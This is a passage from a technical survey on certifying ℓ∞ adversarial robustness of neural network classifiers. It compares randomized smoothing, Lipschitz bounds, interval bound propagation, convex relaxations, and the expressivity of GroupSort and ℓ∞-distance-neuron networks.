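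Datasets with larger images usually pose harder tasks, however, so the extra pixels do more than help cancel noise. Kumar and colleagues compared the median certified radii at σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, for which √d is seven times as large. The Euclidean radius did not increase substantially with the larger images, so the ℓ∞ radius fell almost in proportion to 1/√d.

### Small and large budgets

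Despite the factor √d, converted certificates can still be useful at small radii. They gave the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 in a 2020 comparison by Blum and colleagues, who took competing methods' results from the original papers. Their own smoothed classifier certified 62.6% of the images, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%, and an earlier smoothing method by Salman and colleagues certified 60.8%. Five methods that work directly in the ℓ∞ norm certified between 45.9% and 54.0%.

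To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, Blum and colleagues needed a Euclidean radius of 0.435. They used noise with σ = 0.12, or about 31 steps on the colour scale, and a network can still recognize most CIFAR-10 images under such noise. Their result is well above the roughly 55% that the largest LipNeXt network would certify at 2/255, even though they used no additional training images. But the LipNeXt guarantee is deterministic and takes much less computation.

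In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still describe converted Gaussian certificates as state of the art for ℓ∞ robustness. However, they rely on 2020 work by Yang, Duan and colleagues, so this is not evidence of how these certificates compare with more recent ℓ∞ methods.

Smoothing requires about four times as much noise at 8/255 as at 2/255. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image with 99.9% confidence. This limits the Euclidean radius to about 3.8σ, which is reached only when every copy receives the same label. A radius of 1.74 therefore needs a σ of at least 0.46. With σ = 0.5, about 99.975% of the copies would have to receive the same label. With σ = 1, 96% would be enough, but at that noise level their CIFAR-10 classifier could not certify the median test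 image at any radius.

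## Can a tighter way of computing the bound remove the limit?

The impossibility theorems apply to certificates that multiply one constant per layer. An ordinary ReLU network can compute |x| or the maximum of two numbers, so another approach is to leave its weights unconstrained and bound its output more tightly. Tighter bounds remove the limit on approximation, but they take more computation, and many still cannot be exact for the maximum of two numbers.

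### Bounding two layers together

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, bounded both weight matrices of a network with one hidden layer jointly. The gradient of such a network is W₂DW₁, where the diagonal matrix D again holds the slopes of the ReLUs, each 0 or 1. Instead of the product ‖W₂‖∞ · ‖W₁‖∞, they used the largest value of

‖W₂DW₁‖∞

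over all patterns of zeros and ones in D. Huster and colleagues call this the paired-layer bound.

For |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), the product W₂DW₁ is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are each 0 or 1. Its largest absolute value is 1, which is the correct constant. The layerwise bound is 2 because it takes absolute values before the two terms can cancel.

The paired-layer bound can still be too large, because it includes patterns that no input produces. Huster and colleagues give a 1-Lipschitz function whose network gets a bound of 2 for this reason. Soft thresholding has the same problem:

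relu(x − 1) − relu(−x − 1).

Each unit contributes a slope of 1 when it is active. The two units are never active together, because one requires x > 1 and the other requires x < −1, but the bound adds both slopes and gives 2.

With only one hidden layer, choosing other weights doesn't help. The function's slopes at −2, 0 and 2 are 1, 0 and 1, so the sum of the outer two minus the middle one is 2. A ReLU is active on only one side of its corner, so this total counts each unit's contribution to the slope either once or not at all. The contributions of the units counted once therefore add up to 2. The paired-layer bound includes the pattern in which exactly those units are active, so it is at least 2.

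The bound is looser for functions with more corners. In a zigzag with slopes 1 and −1, the slope changes by 2 at every corner, and each hidden unit can change the slope only once. With n corners, the absolute contributions of all units therefore add up to at least 2n, so either the positive or the negative contributions add up to at least n. The bound is then at least n, although the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1.

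With more layers, joint bounds can avoid the problem. For a and b between −B and B,

max(a, b) = relu((a + b)/2 + B) + relu((a − b)/2) + relu((b − a)/2) − B.

Checking all eight activity patterns gives a paired-layer bound of 1. A similar block computes the minimum. If we connect such blocks in sequence, the product of their bounds is still 1. Neumayer and colleagues approximate an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function using only maxima and minima of affine functions that satisfy the ℓ∞ constraint. ReLU networks made of these blocks can therefore approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain with a certified constant of 1. Each block is in effect a sorting activation built from ReLUs.

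### The cost of joint bounds

A block has eight patterns, but a fully connected layer with n hidden units has 2ⁿ. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid searching through them by using a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices. They write the bound as a maximum over variables that are 1 or −1, and replace each product of two variables with the inner product of two unit vectors. This can only increase the maximum, so the result is still a valid bound. It depends only on the weights, so one computation serves every input. They trained a network on MNIST with this bound as a penalty. The network misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test images, and the bound guaranteed that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%.

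*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) proves that the semidefinite bound for one hidden layer is at most 1.783 times the paired-layer bound. It also extends the semidefinite program to deeper networks. The table shows the paper's results for three MNIST networks. Sampling gradients at 200,000 points gives a lower bound on the true constant.

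| Network | Lower bound from sampling | Semidefinite bound | Layerwise bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 hidden units | 175 | 185 | 579 |
| 2 layers, 256 hidden units | 307 | 425 | 2,697 |
| 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer | 1,131 | 8,327 | 82,370,000 |

For the smallest network, an exhaustive search over activity patterns also gave 175, so the paired-layer bound equals the true constant. For the deepest network, the semidefinite bound is about 10,000 times smaller than the layerwise bound but may still be seven times too large. Computing it took about five and a half minutes per class.

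The semidefinite bound is within a factor of 1.783 of the paired-layer bound, but the paired-layer bound can itself be far above the true ℓ∞ constant, as the zigzag shows. The factor is therefore consistent with Jordan and Dimakis's result that the true constant is hard to approximate. Wang and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Raghavendra and Steurer that, for a closely related matrix norm, guaranteeing a better factor than the semidefinite program's is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture from complexity theory is true.

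*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) still describes semidefinite programming as a leading efficient method. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) split the program into small problems so that the computation grows only linearly with depth, but their bounds are for the Euclidean norm. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact Lipschitz constants for piecewise linear networks. Computing these constants is NP-hard, so exact methods can take exponential time.

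One can also apply semidefinite programming to the scores themselves, as Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang did for ReLU networks of any depth in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) analyses a least-squares version of the attack problem and shows that the certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions and usually conservative for several.

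### Local Lipschitz constants

A certificate at radius ε requires a Lipschitz constant only for inputs within ε of the image. In a small box around the image, many ReLUs are certain to stay active or to stay inactive, which rules out most activity patterns. For soft thresholding with inputs between 2 and 4, one unit is always active and the other never is, so the paired-layer bound falls from 2 to the correct value of 1. With inputs between −2 and 2, either unit may be active, and the bound is again 2.

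*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that exact methods for the local ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant could handle only networks with up to tens of neurons. Its own method bounds the partial derivatives layer by layer with linear inequalities. If time allows, the method tightens the result by splitting the problem into cases where a given ReLU is active or inactive. The bounds were comparable to exact values on tiny networks, and the method also ran on practical convolutional networks. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes this approach as nearly as tight as exact computation.

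### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds the scores without using a Lipschitz constant. It starts from the range of each input value and computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, it combines the worst cases of all the terms. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both bounds.

For the network relu(x) + relu(−x) with x between −1 and 1, IBP gives the range [0, 2], but the true range is [0, 1]. Each hidden unit receives values in [−1, 1] and outputs values in [0, 1]. IBP adds these output ranges as if both units could output 1 at once, although they depend on the same x. When x is between 0.5 and 1.5, the second unit is always zero and IBP gives the exact range, [0.5, 1.5].

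Interval bound propagation (IBP) is never looser than the layerwise bound. Suppose every input value can change by at most ε. An affine layer multiplies the largest distance between a neuron's value and its bounds by at most the matrix ∞-norm, and a ReLU never increases this distance. So if the layerwise bound, which is the product of these norms, is k, both ends of each output interval lie within kε of the network's output on the unperturbed input.

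The intervals depend on the weights as well as on the function. Consider a ramp that is 1 for negative x, falls to 0 between 0 and 1, and stays at 0. Two networks for it are

1 − relu(x) + relu(x − 1)  and  relu(1 − relu(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, IBP gives [−1, 2] for the network with the sum, but it gives the exact range, [0, 1], for the nested network. Its outer ReLU cuts off the impossible negative values.

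### Almost exact intervals for every continuous function

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for every continuous function f on a closed, bounded domain and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose intervals are nearly exact on every box in the domain. If f ranges from l to u on a box, the network's interval contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ].

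The construction cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a subnetwork outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where it is well below. The approximation is the minimum of f plus the sum of the subnetworks' outputs, each multiplied by δ/2.

Each subnetwork adds up a set of bumps and caps the sum at 1. A bump is 1 on one box of a fine grid and falls to 0 within one grid step. If f is well above the slice throughout an input box, some bump equals 1 on the whole box. The sum is then at least 1, so the cap gives the exact interval [1, 1], however imprecise the bounds on the other bumps are. If f is well below the slice throughout the box, all the bumps are 0 there. Only slices near the minimum or maximum of f on the box can have imprecise bounds, at most two at each end, so the total error at each end is at most δ.

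These networks are huge because the number of bumps can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They are also steep. For 784 inputs and a grid step of 1/100, the first layer multiplies each input by 409,600. The layerwise bound would be useless here, although the intervals are almost exact.

### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proved that exact certification with IBP can be impossible even for three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 are labelled negative and 0 is labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1, but there is no ReLU network for which IBP can prove this at all those radii.

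A network that is robust at every radius below 1 must change sign at −1 and 1, so it outputs 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues show that when a ReLU network has the same output at several inputs, IBP's output interval for some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs includes that output. Here the smallest box is [−1, 1], so IBP's bounds for some smaller interval [a, b] inside it include 0. IBP therefore cannot certify any radius large enough to cover [a, b].

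The positive theorem guarantees a network for each radius below 1, while the negative theorem rules out a single network for all of them. Two neurons are enough to see how both can be true. For a chosen r below 1, let

f(x) = 1 − K · relu(x − r) − K · relu(−x − r), with K = 1/(1 − r).

The true robust radius is 1 at all three points for every r. Around 0, both ReLUs are zero up to radius r, so IBP gives exactly 1. At a larger radius ρ, IBP treats both ReLUs as able to reach ρ − r at once, and the lower bound becomes 1 − 2K(ρ − r). This is positive only for ρ below (1 + r)/2, which gets closer to the true radius as r grows but never reaches it. With r = 0, the network is 1 − |x| and IBP certifies radii below 0.5. With r = 0.9, it certifies radii below 0.95, but the slope K has grown to 10.

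Networks with one hidden layer have a stricter limit. Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart with alternating labels and require outputs of exactly 1 and −1 at the points. For any radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot certify a network with one hidden layer at all the points once there are

⌈2/α⌉ + 5

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. Eight points are enough for α = 0.9, and 25 for α = 0.1. A hidden unit that switches on at one point stays active at every later point, so later units have to cancel its slope. The slopes cancel in the network's output, but the widths of the intervals add up. According to Mirman and colleagues, other researchers have shown that two hidden layers are enough for the positive theorem.

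Mirman and colleagues propose that their theorems explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem supports this only weakly, because it concerns radii arbitrarily close to half the distance between examples. For CIFAR-10, the usual radius of 8/255 is less than a third of this half-distance, even for the closest training images with different labels. The positive theorem therefore guarantees that some ReLU network lets IBP certify every training image at 8/255, though it does not cover new images. If training does not find such a network, the cause is the network's size or the training method.

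### Keeping track of relations between neurons

Tighter methods, called convex relaxations, also record linear relations between neurons. The triangle relaxation is the tightest one that treats each ReLU separately. For a ReLU with an input t between −1 and 1, it uses the inequalities

relu(t) ≥ 0, relu(t) ≥ t and relu(t) ≤ (t + 1)/2.

For |x| on [−1, 1], the upper bounds of the two units are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, the exact maximum.

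In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which piecewise linear functions can be represented by a ReLU network whose computed bounds are exact on every box. For functions of one variable, IBP can be exact for all monotone functions, and the triangle relaxation can be exact for all monotone and all convex functions. Whether the triangle relaxation can be exact for the rest was an open question. Relaxations that treat several ReLUs in a layer jointly can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one variable.

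With two inputs, the triangle relaxation already fails for the maximum. On the unit square, it bounds the network x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂) by

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1). IBP gives 2, and the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for the maximum has exact triangle bounds on every box. They zoom in on a point with x₁ = x₂ where every nearby ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on this line. In that region, they can replace the network by one with a single ReLU without loosening the bounds. This must be the network above, up to scaling and shifting, and its bounds are not exact. The exact range is easy to find without any relaxation, since the maximum never decreases when an input increases and one only has to evaluate it at two corners of the box.

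Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) showed in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that a joint relaxation solves this case. If c = relu(x₁ − x₂), a relaxation that considers c together with x₂ can use the inequality c ≤ 1 − x₂, which correctly limits the output c + x₂ to at most 1. Taking the maximum of two numbers at a time extends this to any number of inputs between 0 and 1.

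For general networks, joint relaxations also have a limit. Mao and colleagues proved that even the tightest relaxation of each layer can be off by an arbitrarily large amount on some ReLU networks. The same holds if the relaxation covers a fixed fraction of the layers at once, for any fraction below 1. They also proved that every piecewise linear function has some network with exact joint bounds on a given box, which they contrast with the failure of the triangle relaxation.

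The contrast is weaker than it looks because their proof clips the output to its known range on that one box, and clipping can also make IBP exact on a single box. For example, if m is the network for the maximum above, 1 − relu(1 − m) has the exact IBP range [0, 1] on the unit square. On the smaller square with sides of 1/2, however, IBP still gives [0, 1] instead of [0, 1/2], and the theorem of Baader, Müller and colleagues requires exact bounds on every box. The inequality for c is therefore better evidence for joint relaxations, because it adapts to smaller boxes.

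### Exactness and approximation

IBP and the layerwise bound both lose precision because they add up the absolute effects of several units without checking whether those effects can occur together. This is why they are imprecise for |x| and the maximum.

A standard Lipschitz network of any size has an error of at least 1/4 when approximating the maximum of two numbers. An unconstrained ReLU network with IBP cannot give exact bounds, but its error can be as small as desired.

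On the OR dataset with d inputs, a standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d). For any radius r below 1/2, the nearest-neighbour score of the correct class exceeds the other score by at least 1 − 2r within distance r of an example. If a ReLU network approximates this difference with a small enough δ, its intervals have the correct sign, so IBP certifies the radius r regardless of d.

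Such a network may need steep weights and an enormous number of units, and the theorem doesn't show how to train it. According to Baader, Müller and colleagues, tighter relaxations had led to harder optimisation problems, and the best certified training methods in 2023 all built on IBP, although its strong regularisation severely reduces accuracy. Mao and colleagues suggest training with joint relaxations, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

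## How deep must a network with sorting activations be?

Another option is to keep the easily computed layerwise bound and change the activation instead. An activation that sorts its inputs lets a unit compare several weighted sums directly. With such activations, networks whose weight matrices have ∞-norms of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. The number of layers they need depends on how many values each activation sorts together.

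### Sorting as an activation

GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed, splits the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. MaxMin is the version with groups of two, and FullSort treats the whole layer as one group. Take a layer with the values

(3, 1, −2, 5, 0, 4).

MaxMin returns (3, 1, 5, −2, 4, 0), sorting in groups of three returns (3, 1, −2, 5, 4, 0), and FullSort returns (5, 4, 3, 1, 0, −2).

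Sorting is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose the k-th largest value is v and every value changes by at most ε. At least k values were v or more, and these are still at least v − ε, so the new k-th largest value is at least v − ε. By the same argument in reverse, it is at most v + ε. So each sorted entry changes by at most ε, even if the units change order. If the 4 in the example falls to 3.4 and the 3 rises to 3.6, the second entry of the full sort changes from 4 to 3.6 and the third from 3 to 3.4. Both entries change by 0.4, while the units changed by 0.6.

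A network with MaxMin activations can easily represent the functions that elementwise activations cannot represent with a layerwise bound of 1. Since |x| = max(x, −x), the network can compute the units x and −x, apply MaxMin and select the larger value with the output weights (1, 0). Every row of the weight matrices has an absolute sum of 1, so the layerwise bound is 1. The maximum of two numbers needs only the weights 0 and 1.

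### Why these networks are universal

Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks whose weight matrices have ∞-norms of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded domain. They used the version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem that Murari and colleagues later applied to residual networks. This version requires that the networks can match any values a 1-Lipschitz function could take at any two points, and that the maximum and minimum of two networks are also networks of the same kind.

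The affine functions in Neumayer and colleagues' construction each vary along a single coordinate. They already meet the condition on two points, and a single affine layer can compute each of them.

One network can compute the maximum of two others by stacking their first weight matrices vertically and keeping their later weights in separate blocks. This leaves the absolute sum of each row unchanged, so every ∞-norm stays at most 1. One more MaxMin then returns the larger and the smaller of the two outputs. If one network is shallower, identity layers can make the depths equal, because sorting a sorted pair again changes nothing. The stacking step fails in the Euclidean norm, since stacking two matrices of norm 1 can produce a matrix of norm √2.

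To see that the two conditions are enough, let g be the target function and fix a point x. For every other point y, some network equals g at x and y and stays below g + ε near y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the domain, so the minimum of the corresponding networks equals g at x and stays below g + ε everywhere. The maximum of finitely many such minima, for different points x, lies between g − ε and g + ε.

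With unlimited depth, the group size doesn't affect which functions a network can represent. FullSort can reproduce MaxMin if the biases keep the pairs far apart, and repeated MaxMin layers can sort a whole list by swapping neighbours. The group size does affect how many layers a network needs.

### Three layers of full sorting

Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019) proved in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* that three affine layers with two full sorts between them are enough. Their proof uses the fact that every continuous piecewise linear function is a minimum of maxima of its affine pieces. The first sort finds all the maxima, and the second finds their minimum.

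To keep the maxima apart within a single sort, the network adds a different constant to each set of pieces. Take

min(max(g₁, g₂), max(g₃, g₄)),

where all four functions stay between −1 and 1, and suppose their values at some input are 0.2, −0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. Adding 2 to the first pair and 4 to the second gives 2.2, 1.5, 4.7 and 4.1, which sort to 1.5, 2.2, 4.1 and 4.7. The larger member of each pair always lands in second or fourth place. The next layer reads these two places and subtracts the constants, which leaves 0.2 and 0.7. The other sort then finds the minimum, 0.2.

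The proof that such functions come close to every 1-Lipschitz function contains a slip. Cohen and colleagues scale the slope of an affine function in the wrong norm, so its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant can exceed 1. A slope of 1 or −1 along the coordinate with the largest difference repairs the step. One can also avoid it with an explicit formula. For samples xᵢ with values yᵢ, the function

minᵢ (yᵢ + ‖x − xᵢ‖∞)

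is 1-Lipschitz and passes through every sample. The distance to xᵢ is the maximum of 2d affine functions, two for each coordinate, so the formula is already a minimum of maxima.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that two layers are not enough, because their two-layer FullSort networks failed to learn the "half gable", a surface made of three planes, while a three-layer network learned it. However, a two-layer network with four hidden units can represent this surface exactly, so the failure was in training. A single sort can compute maxima and minima of three functions if one function may appear twice in the input. For example, max(a, min(b, c)) is the second-largest entry of (a, a, b, c).

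The suspicion is nevertheless right for four or more inputs. Consider the function

F(x) = max(min(x₁, x₂), min(x₃, x₄))

at the corners u = (1, 1, 0, 0), v = (0, 0, 1, 1), p = (1, 0, 1, 0) and q = (0, 1, 0, 1). F is 1 at u and v and 0 at p and q, so F(u) + F(v) − F(p) − F(q) = 2. For a two-layer FullSort network, the same expression is at most 3/2. Its errors at the four corners therefore add up to at least 1/2, and one of them is at least 1/8.

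The limit of 3/2 follows from u + v = p + q. Every unit h before the sort is affine, so h(u) + h(v) = h(p) + h(q), and no unit differs by more than 1 between any two of the corners. Let the k-th largest value be α at u and β at v, with α ≥ β. At each of u and v, at least k units are at least β. A unit that is at least β at one of them is at least β − 1/2 at p or q, and a unit that is at least β at both is at least β − 1/2 at both p and q. The number of units that are at least β − 1/2 at p, plus the number at q, is therefore at least 2k. So at p or q, at least k units are at least β − 1/2, which means the k-th largest value there is too. At the other, the k-th largest value is at least α − 1, because sorting is 1-Lipschitz. The expression is therefore at most 3/2 for every position k in the sorted list. Exchanging the pair u, v with the pair p, q shows that it is also at least −3/2. The absolute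 values of the output weights sum to at most 1, so the same limits hold for the whole network.

### Larger groups, fewer layers

Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, calculated how depth and size depend on the group size k. One sort finds the maximum of k numbers, so finding the maximum of m numbers takes log_k m rounds if m is a power of k. For a 1-Lipschitz function with m affine pieces on convex regions, their network has

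2 log_k m + 1 layers and at most (m² − 1)/(k − 1) hidden units.

With 1,024 pieces, MaxMin needs 21 layers and up to about a million units. Groups of 32 need five layers and about 34,000 units.

Tanielian and colleagues measure inputs in the Euclidean norm, but this construction also works in ℓ∞. If a function is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, the absolute values of the weights in each affine piece sum to at most 1, so the first layer satisfies the constraint.

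For general 1-Lipschitz functions on the unit cube, their MaxMin networks reach error ε with depth of order d² · log₂(2√d/ε). In the ℓ∞ norm, the explicit formula based on distances to samples needs fewer layers. A grid of (1/ε)ᵈ samples is enough if 1/ε is a whole number. MaxMin then takes about log₂(2d) rounds to compute the distances and d · log₂(1/ε) rounds to find the minimum. For ε = 1/4, the depth is about 2d, but the number of units still grows exponentially with d.

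### The price of sorting in pairs

Order statistics show why MaxMin networks need depth. In a standard Lipschitz network, a neuron's total change over several pairs of inputs is at most the largest total change of any input coordinate. A MaxMin unit depends on two weighted sums, each subject to this limit. For every pair of inputs, the unit's output changes by no more than the combined changes in both sums, so its total change is at most twice the limit. A network with M affine layers has M − 1 activation layers, so the limit grows to 2ᴹ⁻¹ times the original.

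Zhang and colleagues apply this to the d pairs of corners that each change a different input by 1. On at least one of them, the network's output changes by at most 2ᴹ⁻¹/d, while the order statistic changes by 1. The network therefore has an error of at least

1/2 − 2ᴹ⁻²/d

somewhere on the unit cube, however wide it is.

For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a network with M = 4 layers approximates the maximum with an error of at least 0.495. The constant function 1/2 has an error of 0.5, so three MaxMin activations hardly help. The bound falls to 0.337 with nine layers and 0.173 with ten, and it disappears with eleven. Eleven layers are enough to compute the maximum, since ten rounds of pairwise comparisons reduce 784 numbers to one and the output layer selects it.

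The same doubling limits the radius that a network can certify. On the OR dataset, a MaxMin network with M layers and d inputs can certify a radius of at most 2ᴹ⁻²/d. With four layers and 784 inputs, this limit is about 0.005, or 1.3/255, while the largest radius possible on this dataset is 0.5.

With groups of G, each activation layer multiplies the limit by at most G instead of 2. A three-layer network with groups of 28 can find the maximum of 784 numbers, because 28² = 784.

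Zhang and colleagues use sorting networks to compute the median and other order statistics. A sorting network is made of comparators, which swap two values if they are in the wrong order, and many comparators can work at the same time. A MaxMin pair acts as a comparator. To pass on a value unchanged, the neural network pairs it with a very low constant. Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi showed in 1983 that a sorting network for d numbers needs only depth of order log d. The lower bound for order statistics is therefore tight up to a constant factor.

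### Circuits for every Boolean function

Other Boolean functions need far more depth. Zhang and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks need depth at least on the order of d to represent every Boolean function of d inputs exactly. Their proof converts the network into a logical circuit.

Suppose a MaxMin network outputs the correct 0 or 1 at every corner of the cube. Any two corners are 1 apart, so no neuron can vary by more than 1 over the corners. If a weighted sum changes by 1 between two corners, every input with a nonzero weight must also change by 1, because otherwise the sum would change by less than 1. We can then replace the neuron's weights with a single weight of 1 or −1 on any one of those inputs.

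For example, (x₁ + x₂)/2 takes the values 0, 1/2 and 1. Replacing it with x₁ preserves the values 0 and 1 and rounds 1/2 to 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues show by induction over the layers that a network of the same depth and width can still produce the correct labels after any such rounding. Neurons that vary by less than 1 can have zero weights in the next layer.

After these replacements, every neuron takes at most two values. The larger output of MaxMin is the OR of its two inputs, the smaller output is their AND, and a weight of −1 acts as NOT. The network is therefore a circuit of two-input gates.

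Most Boolean functions have no shallow circuit of this kind, because there are too many functions. A circuit with D levels unfolds into a tree with at most 2ᴰ leaves, each of which is an input, a negated input or a constant. It has fewer than 2ᴰ gates, each of which is an AND or an OR once the negations have moved to the leaves. This gives fewer than (4d + 4)^(2ᴰ) trees, but there are 2^(2ᵈ) Boolean functions. Covering them all requires

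D > d − log₂ log₂(4d + 4).

Zhang and colleagues use Claude Shannon's result that most Boolean functions of d variables need circuits with at least order 2ᵈ/d gates. This result also gives a depth proportional to d.

With 784 inputs, the count gives a lower bound of 782 layers, and 795 layers are enough. The 795-layer construction writes a Boolean function in disjunctive normal form, which is an OR of ANDs with one AND for every corner labelled 1. Each AND of 784 inputs takes ten rounds, the OR of up to 2⁷⁸⁴ terms takes 784 rounds, and the output layer adds one.

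Zhang and colleagues infer that MaxMin networks whose depth grows more slowly than d are not universal approximators. This is correct even though the theorem concerns exact representation. Because there are only finitely many corners, a weighted sum over a limited number of units can match the values that a weighted sum over a very wide layer takes there. If networks of some fixed depth came arbitrarily close to a Boolean function, one of them would therefore represent it exactly. Unlike the bound for order statistics, this result does not quantify the error.

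The counting argument also gives no example of a function that needs so much depth. Familiar Boolean functions need much less. Parity of 784 inputs takes 21 layers, because parities are combined in pairs over ten rounds, and each round takes two levels of gates.

### Was depth the problem on MNIST?

Earlier experiments used MaxMin networks with at most four layers, which had close to zero certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Zhang and colleagues see this as confirmation that shallow MaxMin networks are not expressive enough. The theorems make this plausible but do not prove it, because their worst cases come from examples that differ in a single input.

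The doubling argument also applies to pairs of MNIST images that show different digits. Certifying a radius of 0.3 requires a margin of 0.6. A four-layer MaxMin network cannot reach this margin on all the images if some set of pairs has an average difference below 0.075 at every pixel. The theorems do not establish whether MNIST contains such a set.

MNIST also does not require hundreds of layers. A MaxMin network can compute the nearest-neighbour scores for the training set in 25 layers: 11 for the distances, 13 for the minimum over the roughly 6,000 images of each digit, and one for the output. It would certify the best possible radius at every training image, but its first layer would need about 94 million units.

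The training objective may also explain the result at 0.3. Zhang and colleagues credit that result to Anil and colleagues, who used a hinge loss, which stops decreasing once the margin reaches a target. If we rescale their networks to be 1-Lipschitz, the targets were 0.1 and 0.3. A margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of only 0.15, so a network could reach zero loss without certifying any image at 0.3.

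Cohen and colleagues found more direct evidence of training difficulties. They penalized the product of the layers' norms and compared several depths and group sizes. On points in two-dimensional spirals, a three-layer network with groups of ten did well. Its layerwise bound was 1.20 times the largest gradient found, compared with 2.76 for a four-layer MaxMin network and 3.17 for a ReLU network. On MNIST, however, a two-layer network with groups of ten gave their best ℓ∞ certificates, even though three layers can represent more. They saw no overfitting in any experiment and concluded that optimization was the main difficulty.

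Full sorting was also hard to train for classification. Anil and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST with the ∞-norm constraint, and test error was 4.88% for FullSort and 2.28% for MaxMin. The Lipschitz bound did not cause this gap, since without any constraint FullSort still had an error of 3.53% and MaxMin 1.47%. But FullSort was better than MaxMin at approximating a cone with 512 inputs under a Euclidean constraint. It scored a perfect 1.00 with three layers, while MaxMin scored 0.72 with three layers and 0.88 with seven.

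Deep networks with sorting activations can sometimes be trained. Tanielian and colleagues trained 20-layer MaxMin networks to reproduce a function with 32 linear pieces almost perfectly, but the function had only one input and the weights were constrained in the Euclidean norm, not the ℓ∞ norm.

Zhang and colleagues also point to the computation needed to sort large groups. Anil and colleagues found that this was small compared with the rest of training, although their Euclidean experiments included a computationally intensive step to keep the weight matrices orthonormal.

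The difficulty more likely comes from interference between units, because all the units in a group are sorted together. If changing a bias moves one unit from tenth place to first, the nine units it overtakes each drop a place, and the next layer's weights then apply to different units. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can waste some neurons and prevent others from computing what the network needs.

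## What can networks of ℓ∞-distance neurons represent?

An ℓ∞-distance neuron compares all its inputs at once, like a full sort, but keeps only the maximum. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) built whole networks from these neurons in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*. Two-layer networks of this kind can represent every Boolean function and approximate every function that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, but they may need an enormous number of neurons.

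### A distance in place of a weighted sum

An ℓ∞-distance neuron stores a vector w and a bias b and computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

For x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), w = (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) and b = 0, the differences have sizes 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, so the output is 0.8. The neuron is nonlinear, so it needs no activation function. A small distance means the input resembles w, so a classifier uses the negatives of the last layer's outputs as its scores.

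The neuron is 1-Lipschitz for every w. By the triangle inequality, any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞ + ‖x′ − w‖∞.

The distance from x to w therefore exceeds the distance from x′ to w by at most ‖x − x′‖∞, and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. The bias cancels when we subtract the neuron's outputs at x and x′, so each neuron is 1-Lipschitz. In the ℓ∞ norm, a layer's output changes by the largest change among its neurons, so the layer is also 1-Lipschitz, and so is any stack of these layers.

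The weights can take any values, whereas in a GroupSort network the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix must sum to at most 1. The proof also covers convolutional layers, in which each neuron computes an ℓ∞ distance using only a small patch of the image.

### Other distances do not compose

A neuron that measures ℓp distance is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓp norm, by the same triangle inequality. But for finite p, a layer of these neurons is not 1-Lipschitz. For example, if two ℓ2-distance neurons have the same w and the input moves directly away from w by 1, both outputs rise by 1, so the output vector moves by √2. With n neurons, the factor can be as large as n^(1/p), which approaches 1 only as p goes to infinity. Zhang and colleagues point out that AdderNet, an architecture that uses ℓ1 distances to avoid multiplications, therefore has no such robustness guarantee, even against ℓ1 perturbations.

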